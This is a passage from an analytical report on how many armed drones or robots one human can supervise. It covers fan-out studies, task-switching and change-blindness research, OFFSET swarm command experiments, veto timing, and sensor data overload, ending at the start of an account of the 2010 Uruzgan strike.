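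Not every study finds that fan-out overestimates how many robots one person can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* describes simulations of robots surveying an area, in which the largest manageable team was always at least as big as fan-out predicted. The order in which the human handled requests mattered, as did variation in neglect and interaction times. The simulations show what good scheduling could achieve, but a simulated human overlooks a stranded robot only if programmed to, and overlooked drones caused most of the delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

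### Why there is no universal number

Published limits differ widely because the operators were doing different jobs. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares the largest number of vehicles operators controlled effectively in a range of simulations.

| The operator's job | Largest number of vehicles |
|---|---|
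| Navigate a small drone and watch its camera without help | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot or automatic alerts | 2 |
| Approve or reject the computer's plans for several drones | 4 |
| Plan strikes with the help of computer recommendations | 5 |
| Set goals for search munitions that share out the work themselves | 8 |
| Supervise air traffic with a decision aid | 11 |
| Redirect cruise missiles that fly themselves | 12 |

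The limit was four or five when operators had to handle some of the navigation and approve the machine's choices. It reached 8 to 12 only when the computer navigated on its own or acted unless someone vetoed it. The comparison is rough because the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards and most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

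The answer also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. One study in the review assigned penalties for fuel use, delays and missed targets. By that measure, an operator did best with two to four strike drones, and performance became significantly worse beyond about five. If the study had included a very large penalty for attacking the wrong target, the best number might have been lower.

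Even the effect of a veto arrangement varies between studies. It reduced waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. But in work by Ruff and colleagues, which the review also covers, people controlled up to four drones, and their performance and situation awareness were best when they approved each decision.

More vehicles can also make the whole team less effective. Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, asked people to search for victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots. Team performance improved from 4 robots to 8 but declined from 8 to 12. With each increase, workload rose and the average performance per robot fell.

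The number of vehicles a person has just been watching matters too. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched short clips of between 4 and 24 coloured drones flying across a screen. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to report its colour. They were less accurate when the number of drones had jumped by eight since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same. A jump of two made little difference.

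The researchers acknowledge that the task is far simpler than real supervision, but the result matters for planning because fleets can change size suddenly. If one operator falls ill and a colleague takes over eight extra drones, that colleague may do worse than someone who has supervised the larger number all along. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define a universal limit because the limit depends on the task, the controls and the behaviour of the vehicles.

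An armed force that wants to know how many weapons one person can supervise will have to measure it with its own weapons, displays and crews, and measure again when any of them changes. A test on a calm day with working radio links would overestimate the number.

### What a second operator adds

When a fleet is too large for one person, two operators can, in theory, manage it better by sharing all the drones than by taking half each. Under the assumptions behind the queueing table, requests to one operator with seven drones wait 25 seconds on average. If two operators share 14 drones and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls to about 12 seconds, and the share of requests that wait more than 30 seconds falls from 29% to about 15%.

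Real pairs gain less than this suggests. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs on a simulated search for explosives. Some had six robots that looked for bombs inside buildings. Others had those six plus eight more that swept the ground outside for mines. Either member of a pair could command any robot, and if their orders conflicted, the robot obeyed the latest one.

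Each person in a pair controlled over 35% fewer robots than someone working alone. In the version with bombs only, the average fell from 3.5 robots to 2.2. A pair together found about 31 mines in 20 minutes, compared with 28 for one person working alone.

Whetten and colleagues blame the task more than the people. With only five buildings to search, extra robots soon had nothing useful to do, and the mines left after the first few minutes were scattered and hard to find. Pairs that divided the work did better. Among teams with both kinds of robot, the more one person specialised in mines, the more mines the pair found (a correlation of 0.89). This does not prove that specialising caused the success, but it is what one would expect if the two jobs need different kinds of attention.

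The second person did make the work easier. In the harder version, people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone and reported 27% less time pressure. For a weapon, this spare attention may be the main reason to have a second operator, because somebody has to be free to respond when an attack looks wrong. The number of mines found per operator doesn't measure that benefit, so a commander who looked only at that number would conclude that the second operator was a waste.

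Sharing has a risk that the mine search could not reveal. If two people are responsible for vetoing the same attack, each may assume the other has checked it, and the attack may go ahead unchecked. Pairs therefore need a rule that makes one named person responsible for each attack, even if they share everything else.

### Keeping vehicles working is not the same as judging attacks

Most of these experiments measure whether vehicles reach their destinations, find what they are searching for or stand idle. None of the fan-out formulas includes a term for attacking the wrong target, so a drone that efficiently reached and attacked a school bus would count as performing acceptably and needing no interaction.

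Under management by exception, a weapon that never has to stop for operator input has a neglect time limited only by its fuel, so the formula gives a huge fan-out. But wrong attacks become harder for the operator to catch, because a long neglect time means the operator is looking elsewhere while the weapon appears to be working normally.

In one experiment in the 2007 review, Dunlap tested operators with four, six and eight combat drones that proposed their own plans. The proposals were usually correct, and operators came to accept them automatically. With higher levels of automation, the drones destroyed more things that were not targets. If the experiment had measured only how many drones were kept busy, this result would have counted as a success.

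Automating navigation could still help people judge attacks, because an operator who doesn't have to steer has more time for each target. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) found that steering the robots, rather than spotting targets, limited how many robots one person could use in a search. It recommended automating the steering and leaving people to identify targets.

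An operator's ability to judge attacks depends less on the number of weapons than on how many attacks need judging at the same time. In another invented example, an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each attack and spends 70% of the time judging, which allows 126 judgements an hour. If each weapon attacks once an hour on average, then by this calculation one person could supervise 126 weapons.

If five of those weapons reach a convoy together and signal their attacks within the same few seconds, each with a 30-second veto period, the operator can finish judging one attack and perhaps start on another before all the periods end. The rest go ahead without review. Such overlaps are likely because weapons launched together at the same area tend to find targets at about the same time. During the 2003 Iraq war, crews operating Patriot in automatic mode had only about 15 seconds to veto an engagement.

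If the weapons had needed approval to attack, the convoy might have escaped during the delay, and commanders would have complained. Weapons that attack unless vetoed do not wait for the supervisor, so the supervisor's overload causes no delay that anyone could measure.

An armed force could instead limit how many attacks may be pending at once. Software could start each new veto period only after the operator has dealt with the previous attack. The operator's judging time would then limit the rate of fire. But the weapons would lose much of the speed for which armed forces buy them, and the delay could be fatal against a salvo of incoming missiles.

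## What does switching between tasks cost a supervisor?

The estimate that one operator could make 126 judgements an hour included only the time spent judging. It left out the time needed to switch from one problem to the next and anything the operator missed elsewhere on the screen in the meantime. The supervisor may also have other duties. Chen and colleagues expect that soldiers will very likely have to do other jobs while they operate robots.

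People can often do two things at once if one needs little thought, as when a driver chats with a passenger, but a complex decision is much harder to combine with anything else. To judge whether a track is hostile, an operator has to keep its speed, its history and the rules of engagement in mind, and people can hold only a few such things at a time. A second track adds its own facts, which push out the first set or get mixed up with it. So the operator either finishes one judgement before starting the next, or drops the first and has to rebuild it later.

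A supervisor also has to concentrate on individual tasks while watching for alerts, and these demands conflict. Cummings and colleagues explain that concentrating on a task makes people less sensitive to events outside it, whereas watching for alerts means expecting to be distracted. An operator who studies one track as carefully as needed is therefore more likely to miss the next alert.

### Slower answers after a switch

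Psychologists measure the basic effect of switching by comparing people who alternate between two tasks with people who keep repeating one. Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans did this in *Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching* (2001), with arithmetic problems and with shapes that participants classified by different rules. According to Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003), people respond substantially more slowly just after a switch and usually make more errors.

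Rogers and Monsell tested whether preparation removes the cost of switching in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995). Participants saw pairs of characters and classified either the digit as odd or even or the letter as a consonant or vowel. In five of the six experiments, the task changed on every second trial, so participants could predict each switch. The cost shrank as preparation time rose to 0.6 seconds, but a large cost remained even at 1.2 seconds. This remaining cost affected only the first trial of the new task, so people apparently finish preparing for a task only once they have started doing it.

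Researchers still disagree about what these experiments measure. Hazeltine (2024) notes in *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?* that they have not even agreed on what counts as a switch. For a supervisor, the length of the delay matters more than its cause. Sorting letters and digits takes a fraction of a second, and a delay that is large relative to that would hardly be noticeable in a 15-second veto period. But judging a track takes far longer, and the supervisor has much more to rebuild mentally after a switch.

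### Picking up an interrupted task

Altmann and Trafton, in *Task Interruption* (2004), studied a job closer to a commander's. They had 96 students plan attacks with simulated tanks, which needed the right amounts of scarce fuel and ammunition. Ten times every 20 minutes, the computer replaced the plan with a radar display, and the students spent 30 to 45 seconds classifying tracks as friendly or hostile. When the plan came back, they took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first mouse click, compared with the usual 1.9 seconds between clicks.

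If a similar delay of about two seconds came before every judgement, the operator with 126 judgements an hour would manage about 115. An armed force could easily accept that. The delay is more serious within a single attack, because 3.8 seconds is a quarter of the time Patriot crews had for a veto in 2003. A click also shows only that someone has resumed the task, and they may not yet have remembered everything they knew before.

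Sometimes people leave out part of the interrupted task. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew in 1987. Air traffic control contacted the pilots with an updated clearance during a checklist. The pilots forgot to finish the checklist and tried to take off with the wrong flap setting, and 154 passengers and crew died in the crash.

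The length of the interruption matters too. A Sandia study, *Measuring the after effects of disruption on task performance* (2017), found that interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes harmed reading, visual search and monitoring. In the monitoring task, the harm was not proportional to the length of the interruption. The researchers suggest that there may be a threshold length, which is shorter when the situation changes faster. If so, a phone call that does no harm on a quiet patrol could be too long during a raid.

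### Changes that happen while the operator looks elsewhere

The students in Altmann and Trafton's study returned to an unchanged tank plan, but an air defence operator who looks away for 30 seconds returns to a different picture and has to work out what has changed by comparing the screen with memory. People are surprisingly bad at this. Psychologists use the term "change blindness" for the failure to notice a visible change.

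DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, tested change blindness on a naval combat display with only eight objects of interest. Participants had to pick out the object that had changed, and on nearly a third of the trials they needed two or more attempts. On 15% of the trials, they made three wrong choices and after that did no better than guessing. They had still noticed most of the changes, since somebody guessing from the start would need a second attempt on seven trials out of eight. But a real operator often has no one to tell them that their first choice was wrong.

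In an experiment reported in *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006), people monitoring aircraft on a map missed up to 48% of the significant changes that occurred during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. They also missed 30% while watching continuously, so interruptions explain only some of the missed changes. Participants in a related study overestimated how well they could detect changes, so an operator who feels up to date after an interruption may not be.

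Changes are also harder to notice when they happen at the same time. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people monitoring a military map noticed a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% when two others happened with it. They noticed all three changes only 37% of the time. Paula Durlach, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, found that detection of a changed icon dropped below 50% when the change coincided with the end of another task. A weapon's supervisor might therefore miss a track changing course just as they finish vetoing an attack on another.

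A supervisor can look in the right place and still fail to act. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, tracked the eyes of students defending a simulated ship against aircraft. When an aircraft turned hostile, the students looked at it within 15 seconds about nine times in ten, but they still failed to act on some of the aircraft they had looked at. An armed force could therefore use eye tracking to detect that an operator never looked at a target, but not to confirm that the operator understood what was there.

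### Operators who kept chatting

Cummings found another problem by accident, in the experiment in which 42 Navy personnel supervised Tomahawk missiles. To measure their workload and situation awareness, she had added a chat window where they received questions such as how many targets they had destroyed. The chat window was realistic, since chat was a primary means of communication between Navy ships during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

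The participants knew from repeated instruction that retargeting missiles was their most important task and chat their least important. Many still answered every chat question before turning to an urgent retargeting problem. Cummings classed people as fixated on chat if they were still answering a message ten seconds after an alert to retarget a missile. These people performed worse overall, with a correlation of −0.29 between fixation and a score based on the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The relationship held when she took into account other factors, such as the number of missiles.

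A correlation of −0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. Some of the correlation probably arises because the score included decision time, and anyone who keeps typing for ten seconds after an alert will tend to decide later. Cummings had not planned this analysis and calls it exploratory. The correlation is less informative than the fact that many of these naval personnel did the least important job first, despite clear orders about priorities. The experiment doesn't show why, but a question from a superior invites a quick reply, and answering it is easier than choosing a missile.

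Ignoring the messages would not have entirely prevented the loss in performance. Cummings cites work by Gopher and colleagues showing that people lose time and accuracy merely by considering whether to switch tasks. An operator who sees a line of text scroll past still has to decide whether it matters.

### When the fleet changes size

Earlier work can also affect how demanding the next task feels. In two studies, Hunt and colleagues asked a total of 34 volunteers to watch clips of simulated swarms for a vanished drone and rate their workload from 1 to 7 after each clip. In the first study, with 16 people, the swarm grew or shrank by at most two drones between clips. Compared with seeing the same number of drones twice in a row, people generally rated their workload the same or higher after a decrease and the same or lower after an increase.

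The second study, with 18 people, included changes of 4 to 16 drones. The pattern partly held for changes of four drones and disappeared at eight. The researchers suggest that the strain of a larger swarm lingers after a small cut, while a big change causes a mental reset. Part of the pattern may also arise because people choose a number close to their last one unless the new clip is obviously different.

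If the strain lingers, taking two drones away from an overloaded operator may bring little immediate relief. But each clip lasted only seven seconds, so the experiment can't show whether the strain would last for minutes. The participants were online volunteers, and they never gave a drone a task or dealt with one in trouble. The researchers suggest deliberately making large changes in swarm size to clear the lingering workload. This looks like a bad idea for increases, since accuracy fell when the swarm suddenly grew by eight.

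### Can a log show what the operator missed?

St. John and Smallman helped develop a tool called CHEX, short for Change History Explicit, which lists every change in a table beside the map. An operator who returns from an interruption can sort the table and click on an entry to see the aircraft circled. In their experiments, people took 29% longer to find critical changes when the computer circled every changed aircraft on the map than when they used CHEX. Instant replay was worse than no tool, because people still had to spot the changes themselves and were not watching the live picture while they did.

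Vallières and colleagues then tested a copy of the log on people who had more to do. Their 51 students had to classify aircraft, decide which were most urgent, fire missiles at them, and notice when an aircraft turned hostile. Those with the log missed 14.9% of these changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the group with the log rated their mental load higher, at 7.2 out of 10 against 6.3, and let significantly more aircraft hit the ship. They looked at the log only about 2% of the time. In a second experiment, 39 other students only had to notice the changes, and the log greatly reduced their misses and lowered their mental load.

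The log in these experiments was crude. It listed all 33 changes in each four-minute scenario in the same way, though only eight were critical. The first experiment also did not test the log's main purpose, helping people catch up after an interruption, because the students never left the screen. A console could hide the log during an engagement and show it when the operator returns from a break, with the critical changes at the top. That seems worth testing, but a supervisor who returns in the middle of a raid will have the same competing tasks as the first group of students.

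### Holding back alerts

Another remedy is to delay messages until the operator has finished a task. Cummings cites experiments in which this made instant messages less disruptive. But software can track clicks and can't tell when an operator is thinking, so it may interrupt someone who has stopped clicking during the hardest part of a decision. Withholding messages can also leave people uninformed. In her example, the software hides a conversation between two other ships about minor weapons faults because it doesn't concern the operator. The operator's own ship then breaks down and has to hand control of its weapons to one of those ships, without the operator knowing about the faults.

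Delaying an alert about an attack is far more dangerous when the weapon doesn't wait for approval. Suppose the veto period is 30 seconds, and an operator needs 4 seconds to turn to the new attack and 20 to judge it. The software can then delay the alert by at most 6 seconds. With a 15-second veto period, the operator would be too late even with no delay.

Cummings and colleagues cite research by McFarlane in which people performed better when they could negotiate the timing of interruptions than when they had to respond at once. But letting operators decide when to respond does not solve the problem, because under management by exception an operator who answers "later" may in effect have approved the attack. Software can safely delay an alert only if the attack is also delayed, or if the operator will still have enough time to judge the attack.

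*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) compared four levels of computer support for supervising four drones. Management by exception produced the best results on several measures, but also more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target by mistake. The groups were small, so the difference is only weak evidence of this danger.

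### Reminders and a colleague

Altmann and Trafton also tested whether a warning before an interruption helps people resume their task. An alert appeared two, four, six or eight seconds beforehand. Half of the students could still see the tank plan during the warning, so they could note where they were, while the others saw a blank screen. Keeping the plan visible made no difference with two or four seconds' warning, and the benefit was statistically reliable only at eight. Even that evidence is weak, because the difference seemed to arise from students with a blank screen getting slower, and the four experiments taken together did not clearly show a benefit. Cummings and colleagues concluded from this and another study that such cues had not been shown to speed up recovery.

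An eight-second warning would use up more than half of a 15-second veto period, while simpler reminders take no time. The researchers had deliberately moved the mouse cursor and deactivated the window each student was using, so a console that leaves the cursor and window unchanged might make it easier to resume a task.

A colleague can handle some interruptions better than software can. St. John and Smallman cite a study in which team members on an open radio circuit listened for a lull before interrupting. Someone sitting beside the operator can also see when a decision is under way, deal with routine messages, and pass on urgent ones at once. If an armed force cuts a Patriot crew to one person, that person will have to do the communications operator's job too.

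## Does commanding a swarm as a group remove the limit?

One person can control only so many drones if each needs separate attention. But a commander can also give one order to a group of drones and let them divide the work. Such an order takes about as long for twenty drones as for two, so fan-out, which is based on the time each vehicle needs, no longer sets much of a limit. In 2021, two people took turns commanding swarms of about a hundred robots this way. The limit on giving orders mostly did not constrain them, but neither had to decide whether a target was lawful.

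### How a play works

A play is a named group behaviour that a commander calls with one order and the vehicles carry out themselves. The idea comes from team sports, where a few words can start a complicated move because everyone has practised it. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, treat this as a form of delegation and argue that the supervisor and the machine need a shared model of the work, divided into tasks and subtasks. A commander can then hand over a whole task, such as searching a harbour, or specify some of its parts.

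A team led by the company Raytheon BBN built such a system for OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe how it works. To inspect a building from outside, for example:

1. The commander chooses the play "Surveil" and points to the building on a three-dimensional map, or draws an area.
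2. The commander names particular robots, names a group, or leaves the choice to the software.
3. If the choice is left open, the software picks robots that are nearby and have the right equipment. This play needs some drones with forward-facing cameras and one with a camera that faces down.
4. Each robot plans its own route around obstacles and goes to the building.
5. When a drone's battery runs low, another can take its place so that the play continues.

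Planners can also combine many plays into a mission plan and test it in simulation beforehand. One such plan contained eight plays for 91 real robots, and the commander launched it within seconds. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator uses much the same idea and is meant to turn a commander's words into instructions for a mixed fleet.

A plan is quick to start but may not fit what happens next. One OFFSET commander complained that there was no real way to change a plan during a mission. When the robots found something unexpected, the commander had to call new plays.

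### Four robots and eight

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested plays in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two equal teams of robots. Participants supervised up to eight robots by calling plays, setting each robot's waypoints manually, or both. In the first of three experiments, plays helped people win more often and finish sooner against an opponent that might attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could use both methods, although they rated their workload slightly higher.

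The third experiment compared eight sets of controls. Some restricted how general an order could be, or whether a play could go to several robots at once, while others left these choices to the operator. People did better with the flexible controls when they had four robots, but this advantage disappeared when they had eight.

The experiment compared flexible controls with restricted ones, so it doesn't show that plays stop working at eight robots. A likely explanation for the result is that people with eight robots had no time to consider which kind of order suited each situation. If so, a commander who is free to override a play and steer one vehicle manually may rarely have time to do so in a large swarm.

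### A hundred robots in a mock town

OFFSET held its final exercise in November 2021 at a US Army training town at Fort Campbell. The commander worked in a room with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, the robots and whatever they had found. The robots' mission was to gather information, find an important target and secure it.

On the main test days, the team had between 81 and 93 real robots, most of them small drones, plus at least 30 simulated ones. They were not all active at once, because a drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. In the first 35 minutes of a demonstration for visitors, the commander deployed 74 different real robots.

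Both commanders had helped develop the system. They had worked on the project since 2017 and practised for three to eight hours a week. One person could command the swarm, but operating it also took other team members, who swapped batteries, watched for safety problems in the field and ran the software that passed on the orders.

The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Software converted these signals into scores for mental, physical, speech and hearing demands, then combined them with a score for visual demand. A total of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload.

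Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. They also write that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". This is compatible with the low percentage, because the estimates cover about 17 hours, so 3.1% amounts to roughly half an hour, and the commanders reached overload in 8 of the 12 shifts. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams explains that the crossings lasted only a few minutes at a time.

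Overload was more common during the visitors' demonstration, when the team was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible. In that period, 16.2% of the estimates were in overload. A commander whose swarm is attacking may be overloaded more often than the average suggests.

The number of robots was a poor predictor of overload. One commander was overloaded for 9.5% of a shift with 26 simulated robots, but for only 0.5% of a later shift with more than 80 real ones. The longest spell of overload in the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, when the other commander was trying to issue orders while the radio network kept failing. Another lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the same commander tried to work out how many robots were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

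Both commanders said that choosing individual robots for a play added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose. On one occasion the software was assigning real and simulated drones to the same plays, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so the commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand. A play saves work only while the commander can rely on the software to fill in the details. When the commander can't, the number of vehicles again adds to the workload.

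### How far to trust the 3.1%

The workload estimates miss changes in visual demand, a serious gap because watching the display was a central part of the job. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker into the headset, so they took the visual demand score from a model of one person supervising one large drone. They used the model's average, so the score did not rise when the display filled with robots.

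Other errors may have pushed the estimates up. Stress can raise the heart rate as well as effort can, and at the start of the visitors' demonstration the software estimated a very high physical load for a commander who was hardly moving. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

The estimates tended to rise when the commanders had more to do, so they are useful for finding the hardest moments of a shift, but the exact percentages are much less meaningful. The commanders also rated their own workload, usually lower than the software did. They gave these ratings only about every ten minutes, too rarely to catch most spikes.

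### Targets with labels

DARPA represented hostile people, civilians, explosive devices and clues with AprilTags, printed patterns that cameras read much like QR codes. When a robot detected a tag, software looked up the tag's number and put the corresponding icon on the commander's map. A robot "neutralised" an enemy by exchanging a Bluetooth signal with a device at the tag.

Using tags to identify people was a sensible way to test whether a large swarm could move around a town and carry out orders, but it removed the hardest part of supervising a weapon. If the camera read a tag correctly, there was no doubt about whether a person was hostile or a civilian. Nobody had to tell a rifle from a shovel, or decide whether a wounded fighter was still taking part in the battle.

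Adams and colleagues acknowledge that if the system had to recognise real objects, it might make more errors and give the commander more work, but they could only guess how much. Their team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots were often out of contact. Inside buildings, the robots had no contact at all. So a commander who wanted to check an icon would often have had no video to check it against.

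The paper answers the question in its title with "Yes!", which is a fair answer for deploying robots and sending them around a town. The researchers measured the commanders' workload but did not test how well a commander would catch the swarm's mistakes about whom to attack.

### Giving orders and judging attacks

The work of giving orders to an armed swarm grows with the number of groups, and plays reduce it. They do not reduce the work of judging attacks, which grows with the number of targets.

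Suppose a swarm of 100 drones finds 20 possible targets in ten minutes. If the commander does nothing else, they have 30 seconds for each target. The table adds the time spent giving orders, assuming each order takes 15 seconds. During the ten minutes, each drone controlled separately needs one order, and each group needs two.

| | 100 separate drones | 5 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders needed | 100 | 10 |
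| Time spent on orders | 25 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Time left for each of 20 targets | None | 22.5 seconds |

Commanding a swarm as a group makes an impossible job look manageable, but the commander still has to judge each target. If judging one properly takes 40 seconds, 20 targets take more than 13 minutes, even if the swarm needs no orders at all. Better software for calling plays cannot shorten that time.

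If the swarm grows to 200 drones in the same five groups, the commander gives no more orders than before. But if the additional drones find another 20 targets, the commander has about 11 seconds for each target.

The commander could instead approve targets in groups, for example by authorising attacks on every armoured vehicle in a certain valley. Officers have long ordered artillery fire on an area in a similar way, without examining each vehicle in it. Group approval may work well where the area contains only military equipment and the drones recognise that equipment reliably. But the commander judges only the place and the type of target, while the drones determine whether each object belongs to that type. If they mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle, they will treat it as an approved target.

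Another solution is to add people who only judge targets. Judging 20 targets at 40 seconds each takes 800 seconds. Someone who spends 70% of the time judging can do 420 seconds of this work in ten minutes, so the swarm needs two such people as well as its commander. An armed force should therefore base its staffing on the number of targets the swarm is likely to find at its busiest, rather than on the number of drones or groups.

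### Seeing the group and missing the drone

Steering a drone manually is tedious, but it forces the commander to look at that drone. A commander who gives one order to 20 drones loses 20 chances to notice that something is wrong. If 19 drones are following a convoy and one is following a bus, the group label "tracking convoy" is correct for most of the drones but hides the error the commander most needs to see.

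*FleetScape*, the 2026 work on a mixed-reality display, measured something similar. Six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, in separate seven-minute sessions. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked about the mission's progress and the state of the drones, such as how many had stopped and why. A score of 1 meant every answer was right.

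| Drones | Inspection points covered | Awareness of mission progress | Awareness of drones' state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 198 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 382 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 482 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

With more drones, the fleet covered more points and the pilots still had a fairly good idea of how the mission was going. But they knew much less about the drones themselves, and most of that decline came between 5 and 10 drones.

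With five drones, the pilots intervened more often and tried to improve the routes, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone until an alert sounded. One licensed pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. The average workload rating rose from 4.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

The study had only six pilots, too few for precise estimates, and they were inspecting buildings, with no enemy or weapons. They supervised the drones individually, so the study did not test plays. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones by building, which would probably have helped them follow the mission. The researchers caution that grouping is difficult because each drone's own state still matters.

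Group control can also hide changes in which drone is doing what. Software may replace a drone that has run low on power with another whose camera sees the target from a different angle. Losses and replacements can also change the size of the group, and people in the experiments by Hunt and colleagues were less accurate after a large jump in swarm size. When communications lag, even the group's displayed position may be wrong. During one OFFSET shift, which the commander later described as "flying blind," the display fell at least half a minute behind the real robots while the team kept issuing orders.

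### Swarms outside the laboratory

Reports from current wars need careful reading because people use the word "swarm" loosely. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls it one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, routinely applied to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. A hundred drones launched together but flying separate programmed routes demand far less of a commander than a hundred that divide targets among themselves.

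Ukraine already uses group control for deliveries. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator steers each one manually only in the last minutes. The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month, but does not say how many drones each operator handled or what else changed in that month.

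The last minutes of each delivery still limit what one operator can do. If each delivery needs three minutes of manual control, one person can complete at most 20 an hour, however many drones are in the air. Launching the drones in sequence helps because they don't all arrive together. An operator of armed drones would face the same bottleneck if each target needed a decision in those final minutes.

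Ukrainian units also use group control in attacks. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that the unit Lasar's Group has had one operator control a whole raid of five bomber drones to save manpower. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. In the arrangement they describe, the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack, which is management by consent.

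Fink and Westlake develop such systems and want NATO to adopt them. Their figure is good evidence that the software works well enough for soldiers to keep using it. It does not measure how many drones each operator supervised, how long operators looked at a target before confirming it, or how often they confirmed a wrong one.

Other demonstrations remove the operator further from the attack. In June 2026, InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) relayed an announcement by the US company Shield AI that, in a test in Oklahoma, its software had coordinated two very different types of drone, changing their courses and reassigning targets between them without human input. In September, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had chosen a target and successfully bombed it, relying on a map that a person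 had drawn. The Swedish test involved a single drone, so it provides no evidence about commanding a group, but it is an example of a person exercising judgement before the flight instead of during it.

These trials show what the machines can do, but not how well their supervisors catch wrong targets. To measure that, an armed force would have to give a swarm some wrong targets on purpose and count how many of those attacks the commander stops, first with a few targets and then with many. An exercise like OFFSET would need only modest changes. The organisers could replace some tags with actors and vehicles, let the robots misidentify a few of them, and require the commander to approve or veto each simulated attack.

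## What happens when sensors deliver more than anyone can look at?

The commander of a drone swarm judges targets from what its sensors send back, and sensors can collect far more than people can examine. In the early 2010s, US Air Force aircraft were already recording over 1,000 hours of video a day. The figure comes from Lieutenant General Larry James, then the service's head of intelligence, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Insatiable Desire for ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance).

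James was counting all the hours of video collected, whether or not anyone examined them. At the time, one Air Force intelligence squadron in Florida assigned four analysts to most of the drone missions it supported: three to study the video and one to work out locations. At that rate, 1,000 hours of video a day would take 4,000 hours of analysts' time, or 500 eight-hour shifts.

Some sensors film a wide area at once. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, James said that two of these systems, Gorgon Stare and Blue Devil, generated 53 terabytes a day, which he equated with 12 years of video. Watching that once would take about 13,000 eight-hour shifts. Analysts instead look at small parts of the picture and go back to the recording later, for example to trace a vehicle back from the site of a bombing. Reviewing the recording later helps an investigation, but it comes too late for someone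 deciding whether to stop an attack.

In 2010 James's predecessor, David Deptula, predicted that the Air Force would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* reports that the research organisation RAND urged the service to add analysts. More analysts can examine more video, but they still have to get what they see to the person who decides whether to attack.

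### How one drone's video reached a ground commander

On 21 February 2010, US Army helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan after a Predator drone had followed them for hours. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. Major General Timothy McHale investigated for the US military, which later released a file of more than 2,000 pages. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the strike from that file in a three-part essay, which begins with *Under Afghan Skies (1)* on Geographical Imaginations.

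The Predator's video travelled by satellite to Germany and then by cable to its crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched it too, as did staff at special forces operations centres at Kandahar and Bagram in Afghanistan. Video is easy to copy, so any number of people could watch at once.

Most other information travelled as words. Interpreters on the ground and a linguist aboard a gunship translated intercepted Taliban radio messages. The analysts in Florida typed what they saw into a chat room, and an intelligence coordinator at Creech read their messages to the drone's pilot. The pilot then radioed an air controller on the ground, who told the commander of the special forces team. That commander had the authority to order the strike but could not see the video.

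Similarly, radar tracks in air defence units appear on a shared display automatically, but people have to add outside information such as flight plans.

A queue forms wherever many observations have to pass through one person. During the night, the Florida unit doubled the number of people watching the vehicles on video, but everything they noticed still had to go through one coordinator, one pilot and one air controller.

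### Three vehicles before dawn

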